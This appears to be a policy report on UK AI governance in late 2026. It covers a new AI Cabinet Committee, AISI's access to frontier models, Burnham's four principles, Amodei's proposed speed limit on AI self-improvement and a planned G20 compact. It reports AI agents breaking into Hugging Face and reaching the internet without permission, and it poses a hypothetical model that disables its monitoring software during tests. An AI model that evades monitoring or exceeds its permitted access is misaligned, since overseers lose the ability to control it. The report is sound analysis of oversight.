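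The committee's decisions bind only the government. A Cabinet committee has no legal powers over companies, so it could not order Anthropic to hand over a model or OpenAI to delay a release. Its members can agree to use their existing legal powers or to ask Parliament for new ones. They can also decide which AI systems departments buy, which may matter to a company that wants government contracts.

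Many former ministers have a low opinion of these committees. In interviews with the Institute for Government, Jim Knight and Lynne Featherstone each called them a "waste of time". John Healey recalled very few whose decisions had not essentially been prepared in advance, and David Hanson said that "really the decisions were being made somewhere else". Some rarely need to meet, because ministers can agree a proposal by writing to one another.

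These critics were mostly describing their time in junior posts, when they may have joined a discussion after more senior colleagues had settled it. Hanson's complaint should apply less to a committee chaired by the Prime Minister, since he is usually the one settling matters "somewhere else". Healey's is harder to dismiss, because Burnham has little time to study AI in detail and will depend heavily on the people who write the committee's papers.

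### What the government announced

The Prime Minister's Office announced the committee's chair and purpose, but not its members, terms of reference or first meeting date. It also did not identify the secretariat, the civil servants who arrange the agenda, circulate papers and record ministers' decisions.

It is normal to leave out such details on the first day. The Cabinet Office publishes members and terms of reference in its list of committees, often late. Keir Starmer's government took three months after the 2024 election to publish its first list, and between November 2020 and October 2021 the press reported new committees while the government published no list. The lists do not include meeting dates or secretariats, and the terms of reference are usually a single sentence beginning "To consider matters relating to".

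The committee also partly restores one that Burnham had dropped, though with a narrower subject. In May the Cabinet Office listed a Digital and Technology committee under Starmer, chaired by the Prime Minister. Its other members were the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the Science Secretary and the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister who coordinates the government's work. Burnham then cut the number of full committees from ten to five, not counting their sub-committees and the emergency committee known as COBR. The UK government list from his time in office has no committee for AI or for technology in general.

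Burnham's choice of members will probably be a better guide to his intentions than the terms of reference. If he copied Starmer's model, he would sit with the Chancellor, the First Secretary of State (Louise Haigh) and the Business Secretary (Jonathan Reynolds). That group would be well placed to discuss growth and public spending, but none of its members runs a department that deals mainly with security. The National Security Council, also a Cabinet committee, includes the Home, Foreign and Defence Secretaries and the security minister. An AI committee drawn largely from the council would suggest that Burnham was mainly worried about the dangers of AI.

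Making one committee responsible for both promoting and restraining AI has some risk. A minister who promises faster hospital appointments can point to a benefit that voters will notice, whereas a minister who argues for caution is usually trying to prevent something that may never happen. Ministers who urge caution could therefore lose most of the arguments. But two separate committees would probably be worse, because their decisions would conflict and the Prime Minister would still have to choose between them.

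### Who was responsible before November

In July, Burnham broke up the science department, which had handled much of the government's AI policy. Enterprise Nation's *PM brings AI to cabinet as tech department merged with business* reported that he folded it into a larger department for business, innovation, science and trade. He put Reynolds in charge, and Liz Kendall, the Technology Secretary, lost her job. The culture department also regained "Digital" in its title.

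Other work moved to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Stack's *Patrick Vallance put in charge of new UK AI taskforce* describes this as a home for Downing Street, its new Manchester branch (No.10 North) and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. The arrangements after July looked like this:

| Person or body | Job | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Kanishka Narayan | AI minister; leads the AI Taskforce | The Prime Minister |
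| AI Taskforce | Directs and carries out the AI strategy; spreads the use of AI in public services | Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo |
| Lord Vallance | Chairs the AI Taskforce | The Prime Minister |
| AISI | Tests frontier models and researches their risks | The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Absorbed the former science department | Jonathan Reynolds |

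The Taskforce has an odd chain of command. In *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Cabinet Office wrote that Narayan would lead the Taskforce and that it would report to him and Romeo. But Vallance, its chair, reports directly to Burnham, so he can bypass Narayan. The Taskforce also sits with Louise Haigh in the new office. This may work well while they all agree, but if they disagree, it is unclear whose view prevails until Burnham steps in.

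The Cabinet Office moved responsibility for AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also contains the Taskforce. It did not say that AISI would report to the Taskforce, though this is easy to assume because the same announcement covered both. If the two are simply part of the same office, there is less reason to fear that a unit charged with spreading AI will edit AISI's warnings. The announcement did not name the minister responsible for AISI, but Narayan and Haigh are the obvious candidates.

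Narayan, a venture capitalist before he became an MP, had been a junior minister for AI and online safety since September 2025. Sifted's *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026) reported that some critics thought that remit too wide, and his new post concentrates on AI. Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reported that he works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

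"Cabinet-level" slightly overstates Narayan's position, because he formally attends Cabinet without being a full member. He is also not a named member of any committee on Burnham's list, although chairs can invite other ministers when the agenda calls for it. So for the government's first four months, the minister for AI could speak at Cabinet but had no regular place on the committees that settle many of its decisions. A permanent seat on the new committee would give him one.

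Wilson (2026), in *Breaking up the science department is a setback for Britain's AI ambitions*, argued within a week that spreading AI across four departments was a mistake that Burnham would come to regret. The new committee looks like a partial answer to that criticism. Before November, ministers could have taken AI disputes about growth to the National Economic Council, those about security to the National Security Council, and those about public services to the Domestic Affairs committee. Many AI disputes involve all three. A single committee could hear the whole dispute, provided the right ministers belong to it.

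The committee does not reunite the staff or budgets that Burnham divided in July. If the Taskforce and the business department are both working on the same problem, ministers can tell one of them to stop, but they have to know about the overlap first.

### Following a warning from AISI to ministers

Suppose AISI is testing an American company's new model ten days before its release. In a few runs, the model disables the software monitoring it. The testers cannot tell whether it would do this in ordinary use, and the company thinks the test was unrealistic.

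The institute knows about the fault only because the company chose to share the model. On 4 September, in the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Dame Chi Onwurah asked Narayan what requirements companies faced to report incidents such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and whether he thought those requirements adequate.

The institute's directors then have to decide whom to tell. The July and November announcements do not specify how serious a finding must be before it goes to a minister, or how quickly it should get there. A concern about a single model would most naturally go to Narayan. It could also go to Louise Haigh or Romeo, or straight to Burnham, as the directors' letter did on 29 November. Burnham responded quickly to that letter, but he was already preparing a statement on AI and might not read a technical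 warning so promptly in an ordinary week. It is also unclear what the directors should do if Narayan thinks they are exaggerating. Vallance has a stated right to report to the Prime Minister, but the July announcement gives the directors no equivalent right.

If Narayan takes the warning seriously and wants a collective decision, the AI Cabinet Committee seems the obvious place for it. The National Security Council could also be suitable, because its terms of reference cover national security and resilience. If the model were already in use and causing damage, ministers would probably meet as COBR, which handles national emergencies. The Prime Minister's Office did not explain how responsibilities are divided between the new committee and the other two bodies. The choice of body could affect the outcome, since the Home and Defence Secretaries belong to the National Security Council and Narayan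 does not.

The announcement does not specify who will turn the test results into a paper that ministers can read in a few minutes, which is probably its most important gap. AISI, the Taskforce or a secretariat elsewhere in the Cabinet Office could write it. The testers' main finding is uncertain, and a summary could easily make it sound trivial or conclusive. Ministers could guard against that by questioning the testers directly. The entries for the National Security Council and most other committees provide for inviting other ministers but do not mention officials. Officials may attend anyway, but nobody has announced whether AISI's directors will have a regular place at the new committee.

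With ten days left, the committee might meet or settle the matter by correspondence. Correspondence is quicker to arrange, but it suits proposals that most ministers already accept. It would also give them little chance to test the company's claim that the experiment was unrealistic. The announcement did not set a timetable for urgent decisions or say who would chair meetings if Burnham were abroad. Starmer's technology committee had a deputy chair.

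If the ministers agreed with AISI, they could instruct every department not to use the model, have the NCSC warn hospitals and power companies, and share the findings with allied governments. They could also ask the company to postpone the release, but they could not compel it to. Forcing a delay would require a new law, which would have to go through the Cabinet committee for legislation and then Parliament, and the model would be on sale long before that.

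## The four principles and what each would require

The AI Cabinet Committee can bind ministers but has no power over the companies that build frontier AI. Burnham proposed four principles for those companies and the governments that might regulate them: control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. He offered them to the MPs as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails". Each is a sentence or two long and has no legal force, so their effect depends almost entirely on details that governments have yet to agree.

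### The spoken and written versions

Burnham listed the principles in his spoken answer to Byrne, and Downing Street used its own wording in the press release. The table compares Byrne's record of the session with the press release.

| Principle | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Control | "Control at every level": AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene | The same, without "at every level" |
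| Transparency | Governments and the public know the risks; developers share what they know and report incidents "rapidly" | Almost the same, with developers "quick to report incidents" |
| Independent verification | Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks effectively, "potentially embedded within the AI labs" | Independent experts can check that developers manage the risks |
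| AI for good | Maximise the benefits while closing down the risks; "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors" | AI is "built for science and medicine" and kept from bad actors |

The most important difference is over verification. An expert embedded in a laboratory can question its researchers and look at its records, while an outside expert sees only what the company sends. Burnham said only "potentially", so he had not committed to embedding experts, and his office may have dropped the phrase to save space. But someone who read only the release would not know he had raised the idea.

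The two versions of AI for good also suggest different rules. Concentrating models in the hands of good actors seems to mean that developers should approve people before giving them access. Keeping models from bad actors could mean giving access to everyone except those a developer has reason to exclude. Prior approval would affect far more people, since most users have given developers no reason to trust or distrust them.

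### Control

Under Burnham's first principle, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it doesn't and step in. The July incidents showed that noticing a problem and stepping in can fail separately, since OpenAI's staff saw alarms but let the tests continue, while AISI's staff noticed the problem three days late but then acted quickly. Following the principle would require a developer to monitor agents while they run and give a named person the authority to stop a run when an alarm sounds.

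The demand that AI does what people want is harder to meet. No current model always does, so the demand, taken literally, would rule out every frontier model on sale. Burnham presumably meant that failures should be rare and minor enough to tolerate. Somebody would then have to decide how rare, and whether the same standard applies to a chatbot and to an agent working on a power company's network.

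"At every level" could mean that governments, as well as developers, should be able to intervene. On the day of the hearing, Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a possible American law along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would let the government block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company that developed it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports the power but expects arguments over every use of it because the science of assessing these risks is still poor.

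None of the four principles mentions recursive self-improvement, so it is unclear whether they would forbid it. On a loose reading of control, a company could let AI design, train and test its own successor if people could follow the process and stop it. On a strict reading, taking people out of the process is already a loss of control. The Prime Minister's Office came closer to the strict reading when it described a tipping point at which AI improves itself in ways that people can't "fully understand or guarantee we could control". Even so, its objection was to a lack of understanding and guarantees, and a developer might one day claim to have both.

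For now the two readings have the same result, because nobody can offer that guarantee without the evidence that de Zoete and Burnikell found lacking. The principle of control should therefore rule out self-improvement without human involvement today, but might permit it later if safety research goes well. Burnham did not draw that conclusion himself, though it seems to follow from his statement.

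It would still leave open how much automation is too much. Amodei's essay, as Lifland quotes it, treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to make their chips' calculations more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other, a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Most of what METR found at Anthropic lies in between, and a rule would need to draw a line there that an inspector could recognise.

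### Transparency

Burnham wanted developers to tell both governments and the public what they know, but the two can't always receive the same information, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a company would help other attackers. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's evidence. A workable rule would probably require a full account for a government body and a shorter one for everyone else, with someone other than the company deciding what to leave out.

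Reporting "rapidly" also needs a definition, but what developers must report matters more than the deadline. If the law had required developers to report harm to outsiders within 24 hours of discovering it, OpenAI's report on its break-in at Hugging Face would have been due on 20 July, the day after OpenAI detected the suspicious activity and four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. If the law had also covered agents reaching the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. A regulator who received that report might have asked why the tests were continuing.

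Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act already imposes a reporting duty for frontier models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends on one definition whose scope is uncertain. OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public library of code, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. If so, a country that copied the duty without clarifying the definition could expect similar gaps in reporting.

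Incident reports also arrive after something has gone wrong. Amodei's proposed law would require a company to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. The assessments would address the AISI directors' concern about late evidence fairly well. Burnham's wording, that developers should be open about "what they know", could be read broadly enough to cover them, but it could also excuse a developer for risks it had never looked into.

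### Independent verification

To verify that a developer is managing its risks, an outside checker has to see the monitoring records and the decisions that followed, and preferably talk to the people who made them. The checker can learn little about this from the model alone. Someone who had tested OpenAI's models in June might have found that they were good at hacking, but would not have learned about the alarm on 27 June or the advice to carry on.

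Embedded evaluators are meant to provide this. They work inside a company but not for it, and Amodei wants the law to give them roughly the access employees have. They would judge whether the company's safety practices are adequate and whether it follows them. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, compares them to bank supervisors. Amodei writes that Anthropic has already begun working with some.

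Access is not enough if the company decides what happens to the findings, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which a group of campaigning organisations issued in September, calls for auditors to choose what they test and investigate, and to be free to publish. It refers to minimum conditions for embedding evaluators that more than 200 experts had signed. Both arrangements would fit either version of Burnham's sentence, but only the auditors' freedom to publish would have answered Byrne's complaint about the redactions.

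A checker also needs a standard to check against. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework that OpenAI had put to American policymakers and found that most of what it needed to work did not yet exist, including measurement methods, threshold definitions and institutions to carry out the assessments. Until AISI's promised standards or something like them exist, two competent evaluators could disagree about whether the same company had passed.

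### AISI's access in September

Britain learned in September that it could easily lose its own means of verification. For several weeks it was doubtful whether the companies would still let AISI test their models before release.

Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, probably the one Ed Davey asked Burnham about on 9 September. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) presented the request as the institute's second setback within a month. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

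The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, though some headlines made it look as though the companies had turned against AISI. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies". In its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the government on wider access, which fits that account. Neither company would explain itself to reporters, so it is hard to know how willingly they complied.

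The delay is understandable, because a model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software could do damage if it leaked, and a government will want to repair its own networks first. But the delay could remove most of the value of AISI's tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that an executive order in June had set up a voluntary American review of up to 30 days before a model's release. If a company allowed exactly 30 days and the Americans used all of them, AISI would get the model on the day the public did. AISI also could not rely on the American results, because the White House did not plan to publish even the framework for its reviews, according to Fortune (2026).

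On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change, and Narayan gave some of the credit to a recent summit the King had hosted. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) quotes both answers.

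AISI has had access to both companies' models since. Its October replay of the Mythos 5 incident included Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had held back, as well as Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The test dates alone do not show that AISI had each model before release, as Narayan had promised. Still, the September request seems only to have delayed AISI's access.

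The access remains voluntary, and the White House could make the same request again. This complicates Burnham's third principle, which he aimed at developers, because in September the developers were apparently content to let AISI check their models until the White House asked them to wait. If a British law required companies to share their models and Washington told them not to, American companies would probably obey Washington. For independent verification to work across borders, the United States would have to agree to let foreign experts see its companies' models, and agree on when.

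### AI for good

The American government has also played a large part in deciding who counts as a good actor. In June, O'Brien reported, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved. The government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, two weeks after effectively banning the model. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* later relayed a CNBC report that both companies' lists of trusted partners needed official approval. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

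A short list of approved users is probably the most reliable way to keep a dangerous model from criminals, but it also excludes nearly everyone else. A British hospital trust that wanted to find security holes in its own network might have to wait for an American official's approval while attackers used the tools they already had. OpenAI said at the time that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

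Developers can instead offer a model widely and restrict what it will do. They train it to refuse some requests, and they use separate programs, called classifiers, to detect and block apparent misuse. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improve, according to Parekh. Developers also have to stop anyone stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because whoever has the weights can run the model on their own computers without the developer's classifiers.

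Some developers publish their weights deliberately. Anyone can then download the model, and the developer can't check who they are, watch what they do or take the model back. Users can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. Burnham's principle of concentrating models in the hands of good actors can't be applied in practice to such a model once it is public. If he meant the principle to cover every frontier model, no one could publish a frontier model's weights. He did not tell the MPs that he wanted this, and it would be a much bigger step than his mild wording suggests.

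There are good reasons to hesitate over it. Researchers can study an open model in ways that a company would not allow with a closed one, and a country that holds the weights doesn't have to worry about losing access, as Britain did in September. In August, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported on an open letter that made the case for open models. A compromise would let developers publish models below an agreed level of danger and require independent tests before they published any near it. The tests would need to be stricter than for a closed model, because a mistake would be permanent.

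The American review does roughly the opposite. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reported that the review would apply only to closed models, which their developers can still withdraw. This is defensible while the most capable models are closed. But the NCSC found that attackers were already using cheap open models, so Anthropic and OpenAI could follow the fourth principle fully without affecting those attacks.

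### How far the companies agree

Burnham told Byrne that people in the laboratories wanted intervention, but he did not name them. His office published his questions to Amodei and Hassabis without their answers, and he had not yet spoken to Altman. None of this shows that any of the three has accepted the four principles.

There is good public evidence for Burnham's more general claim. According to Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees, from every American frontier company, signed a letter asking their government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Parekh reports that Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft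 all backed Amodei within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, credits the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI with proposing on-site inspectors. These would be fairly close to the embedded experts that Downing Street left out of its release.

The companies agree less about the law that should go with it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI's framework gave the most detail on pre-emption, under which a federal law would stop American states from making their own. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) often criticises Amodei but strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

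### Amodei's speed limit

Three of the five elements in Amodei's proposed law (risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators) largely overlap with Burnham's principles of transparency and verification. The other two go further than anything Burnham asked for in his statement. One would block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, and the other would limit the speed of self-improvement.

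Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. According to Parekh, it can still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January.

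Amodei presents the wait as a way to prevent full self-improvement, but a wait alone would only slow it down, because a model could still build its successor without people once the period ended. A 90-day wait would allow about four such generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. Ninety days would give testers a realistic chance of examining each model before it started on the next. Two weeks is short for that, although AISI ran its main November test of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days.

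The wait would delay progress by less than its own length, because the company can continue its research with its previous model. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays the company by *w*(1 − 1/*r*) days. With *r* at 1.5, a 14-day wait delays it by about five days and a 75-day wait by 25. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström was more generous to Anthropic, assuming that research stopped completely during each wait and that six generations remained before AI was beyond control. Even then the 14-day rule gained only 84 days, which he considered hopelessly inadequate.

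Lifland used a fuller model of AI progress and reached similar results. The figures below are medians from very wide ranges. He also assumed that each wait would apply to every small improvement in an AI model, which overstates the policy's effect.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
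| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

He estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since its research continues in the meantime, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. According to Parekh's summary, Amodei argues that six weeks is a real commercial sacrifice because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since the delay could hurt Anthropic commercially and still be of little use to everybody else.

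A speed limit would also be hard to police. An inspector would have to know which model had worked on which experiment, and that probably requires embedded evaluators. The exemption for safety work makes policing harder, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both safety and the product.

### Restricting self-improvement now

Campaigners want to start with a limit that developers could exceed only once they had shown it was safe to do so. AI Safety Connect called on governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". Companies currently set their own limits and assess their own compliance. The statement proposes using those limits as the basis for a common threshold that independent experts would verify, along with shutdown mechanisms and an authority that can enforce the rules. Brakel wants countries to press companies to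 limit self-improvement immediately, as the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged.

Lifland would go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume the work, but only as fast as needed to keep the United States in the lead. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

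Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it and believes that people can build it safely. Much of the disagreement depends on how long the safety work will take. If it needs only another year or two, a modest slowdown in the United States might provide the time. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks no domestic rule could be enough. Given the evidence AISI's directors described, nobody can say with confidence that a year or two would be enough.

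The sceptics have a practical objection to both sides. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and doubted that Anthropic was sincere when it raised the idea in June. Anthropic has since accepted a small delay, which somewhat weakens his case. But Anthropic had said that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed, and they have not yet agreed on a way to show it.

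Amodei and the campaigners are closer than their arguments suggest on the most extreme case, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He wrote that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to allow this, and he does not think any model can do it yet. A ban on that alone would therefore change little for the companies today. They would resist much harder if a government tried to limit the partial automation that already speeds up their work, and it is unclear from Burnham's principles whether he would want such a limit.

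## The plan for a G20 agreement

Burnham wants G20 leaders to turn his four principles into an agreement on AI safety when they meet in Manchester in November 2027. The United States and China have both endorsed some version of human control over AI, so he has a fair chance of getting a text that everyone will accept. Getting them to agree on who would check compliance will be much harder.

### What a G20 presidency can do

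The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. According to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026), its members account for 85% of world output, 75% of world trade and two-thirds of the world's population. It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or court. A different member holds the presidency each year and chooses the priorities, chairs the meetings, invites guests and drafts the leaders' declaration.

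The presidency has a lot of influence over what the leaders discuss, but it can't make them accept anything. G20 declarations are not legally binding, and they require consensus, so a single government can weaken or block a sentence.

Promises of this kind can still matter. When Britain last hosted the summit, in 2009, the leaders pledged an extra $1.1 trillion to help the world economy through the financial crisis. But that promise was largely about public money, which governments control. A promise about frontier AI would be about what a few companies do, most of them American or Chinese, and only their own governments could readily enforce it.

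The G20 has also tried general principles on AI before. At Osaka in 2019, with Donald Trump and Xi Jinping present, the leaders welcomed a set of non-binding principles under which developers should build in safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". This is close to Burnham's first principle. The leaders gave nobody the job of checking compliance, and the principles did not prevent the failures of oversight at OpenAI seven years later.

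If consensus fails, a host can go ahead with the remaining countries. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in 2025, and most of the other members adopted a declaration over its objections. Burnham could also proceed without the United States, but the agreement would then not include the government with authority over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

### The timetable

Burnham announced the plan in September. He pitched Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026), which cites Politico. In his first speech to the United Nations, he argued that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI, according to Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026). By 30 November, the plan had a name and a rough timetable.

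| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Before the Miami meeting | AISI publishes details of new international standards for discussion |
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 leaders meet in Miami, on the dates the White House announced in 2025 |
| 2027 | Britain takes over the presidency from the United States and hosts events around the country |
| 27–28 November 2027 | Leaders meet in Manchester, where Burnham hopes they will agree the compact |

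If the Miami dates hold, AISI had two weeks from Burnham's announcement to publish its standards. It probably had some earlier work to build on, since Burnham had already told other leaders on 9 November that Britain would advance work on international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). But "details" of standards "for discussion" sounds more like an outline than tests that a company could pass or fail. The United States chairs the Miami meeting, so it will have the most say over how much time the leaders spend on the standards.

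After Miami, the next fixed date is the Manchester summit, almost a year after the hearing. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic would make about as much progress in that time as it used to make in two years. Burnham conceded to the MPs that the world could not wait that long, The Straits Times reported, but his office gave no deadline for an agreement before then. Barker suggests that even the existing timetable could "shift dramatically", judging by Burnham's first four months in office.

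Burnham does not have to leave every agreement until the summit. Ministers and officials meet throughout a presidency, and they could agree on a common form for reporting incidents by the spring. A limited agreement like this would respond to the AISI directors' warning better than a single large one, because governments might need the reports well before November.

### What the compact leaves open

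The Prime Minister's Office gave only the Manchester Compact's subject, AI safety, and the four principles on which Burnham wants agreement. It published no draft and did not say who would check compliance.

It is also unclear exactly who would sign. ABC News reported that Burnham wanted the G20 itself to sign. If only governments sign, a company's duties begin when its own government passes a law or makes a deal with it. Companies could also sign, which would be quicker, but they could presumably change their minds.

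Some places that matter to AI are outside the G20. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members either, though both have backed calls for human control. Burnham could invite some non-members as guests, but China would probably refuse to sign if he invited Taiwan.

At least three bodies could do the checking. AISI has the most experience, but it belongs to one government, and China is unlikely to let British officials examine its companies' models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, could help make test results comparable, but inspecting a laboratory is a very different task. Governments could also create a new body, but that would probably take years.

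Burnham offered AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, and the UK's October agreement with Canada suggests what this may involve. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments agreed to share information about frontier risks and good practice in testing. They also planned to work together on technical standards and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

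AISI can lend people and methods fairly freely. It may not be able to share the models, or everything it learns from them, because companies provide them voluntarily and the White House showed in September that it wanted a say in who saw them first. The offer would still help a country with no institute of its own to test models, but that is different from verifying that another government is keeping its commitments.

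The vagueness may partly reflect unresolved arguments within the UK government. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law. Preparing a domestic bill first would have forced them to settle the definitions they now need for the negotiations.

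### The King's meetings

Separately from the G20, King Charles III invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland in the autumn, and about two months of negotiation followed. A few days after the Liaison Committee hearing, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed ten "Dumfries House Principles", according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles.

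The companies promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep people in control of them. They also made commitments on fairness, human dignity and the environment. Hassabis of Google DeepMind added that AI should be a tool for science, not something autonomous to which people "risk ceding control". LaCasse notes that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone, and the King has no power to enforce them.

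The King can get people to attend, and perhaps make it awkward for them to refuse. Narayan partly credited an earlier meeting with restoring AISI's access to new models. Google also signed the King's principles after staying out of a French declaration in November that had more specific demands. A royal invitation may have helped, but companies are more willing to sign a less demanding text.

### Bletchley as a precedent

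Britain has got the United States and China to sign a statement about AI before. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that risks could arise from "unintended issues of control". Sunak had announced the summit only that June, so an agreement of this sort can be prepared in less than a year.

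The declaration required almost nothing of developers. On the second day, a smaller group reached a more practical agreement: several leading companies and a number of mostly allied governments, not including China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. This helped establish AISI's role, but the agreement was voluntary, so AISI had no legal right to the models it was waiting for in September 2026.

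Under Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, Britain refused to sign the leaders' statement at the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025. The United States also refused, while China signed. Starmer's government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Other countries will be making much the same complaint if they ask what exactly "control" means before they sign in Manchester.

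Burnham starts with some advantages over Sunak. Several AI agents have now broken into companies, so the danger is no longer hypothetical, and the heads of the laboratories are asking for rules. But a 2027 agreement that only warned about losing control would repeat what Sunak achieved at Bletchley in 2023. To improve on that, Burnham needs the large group of countries to accept some of what only the small group accepted.

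### The other efforts of autumn 2026

Other governments and the UN were working on similar plans before Burnham spoke to the MPs.

| Initiative | Who is behind it | What they want | Britain's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | At first, 20 countries and the European Commission | Mandatory testing and perhaps an international institution | Not among the first signers |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Six to nine countries and nine or ten companies | Common evaluation, incident alerts and means of shutting models down | Probably signed |
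| US–China talks, November | Trump and Xi | "Joint guardrails", so far undefined | None |
| António Guterres's appeal, 23 November | The UN Secretary-General | A global framework within a year | Could join as a UN member |

#### The Call for Control

The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI crossed certain thresholds. The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control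 call* (2026).

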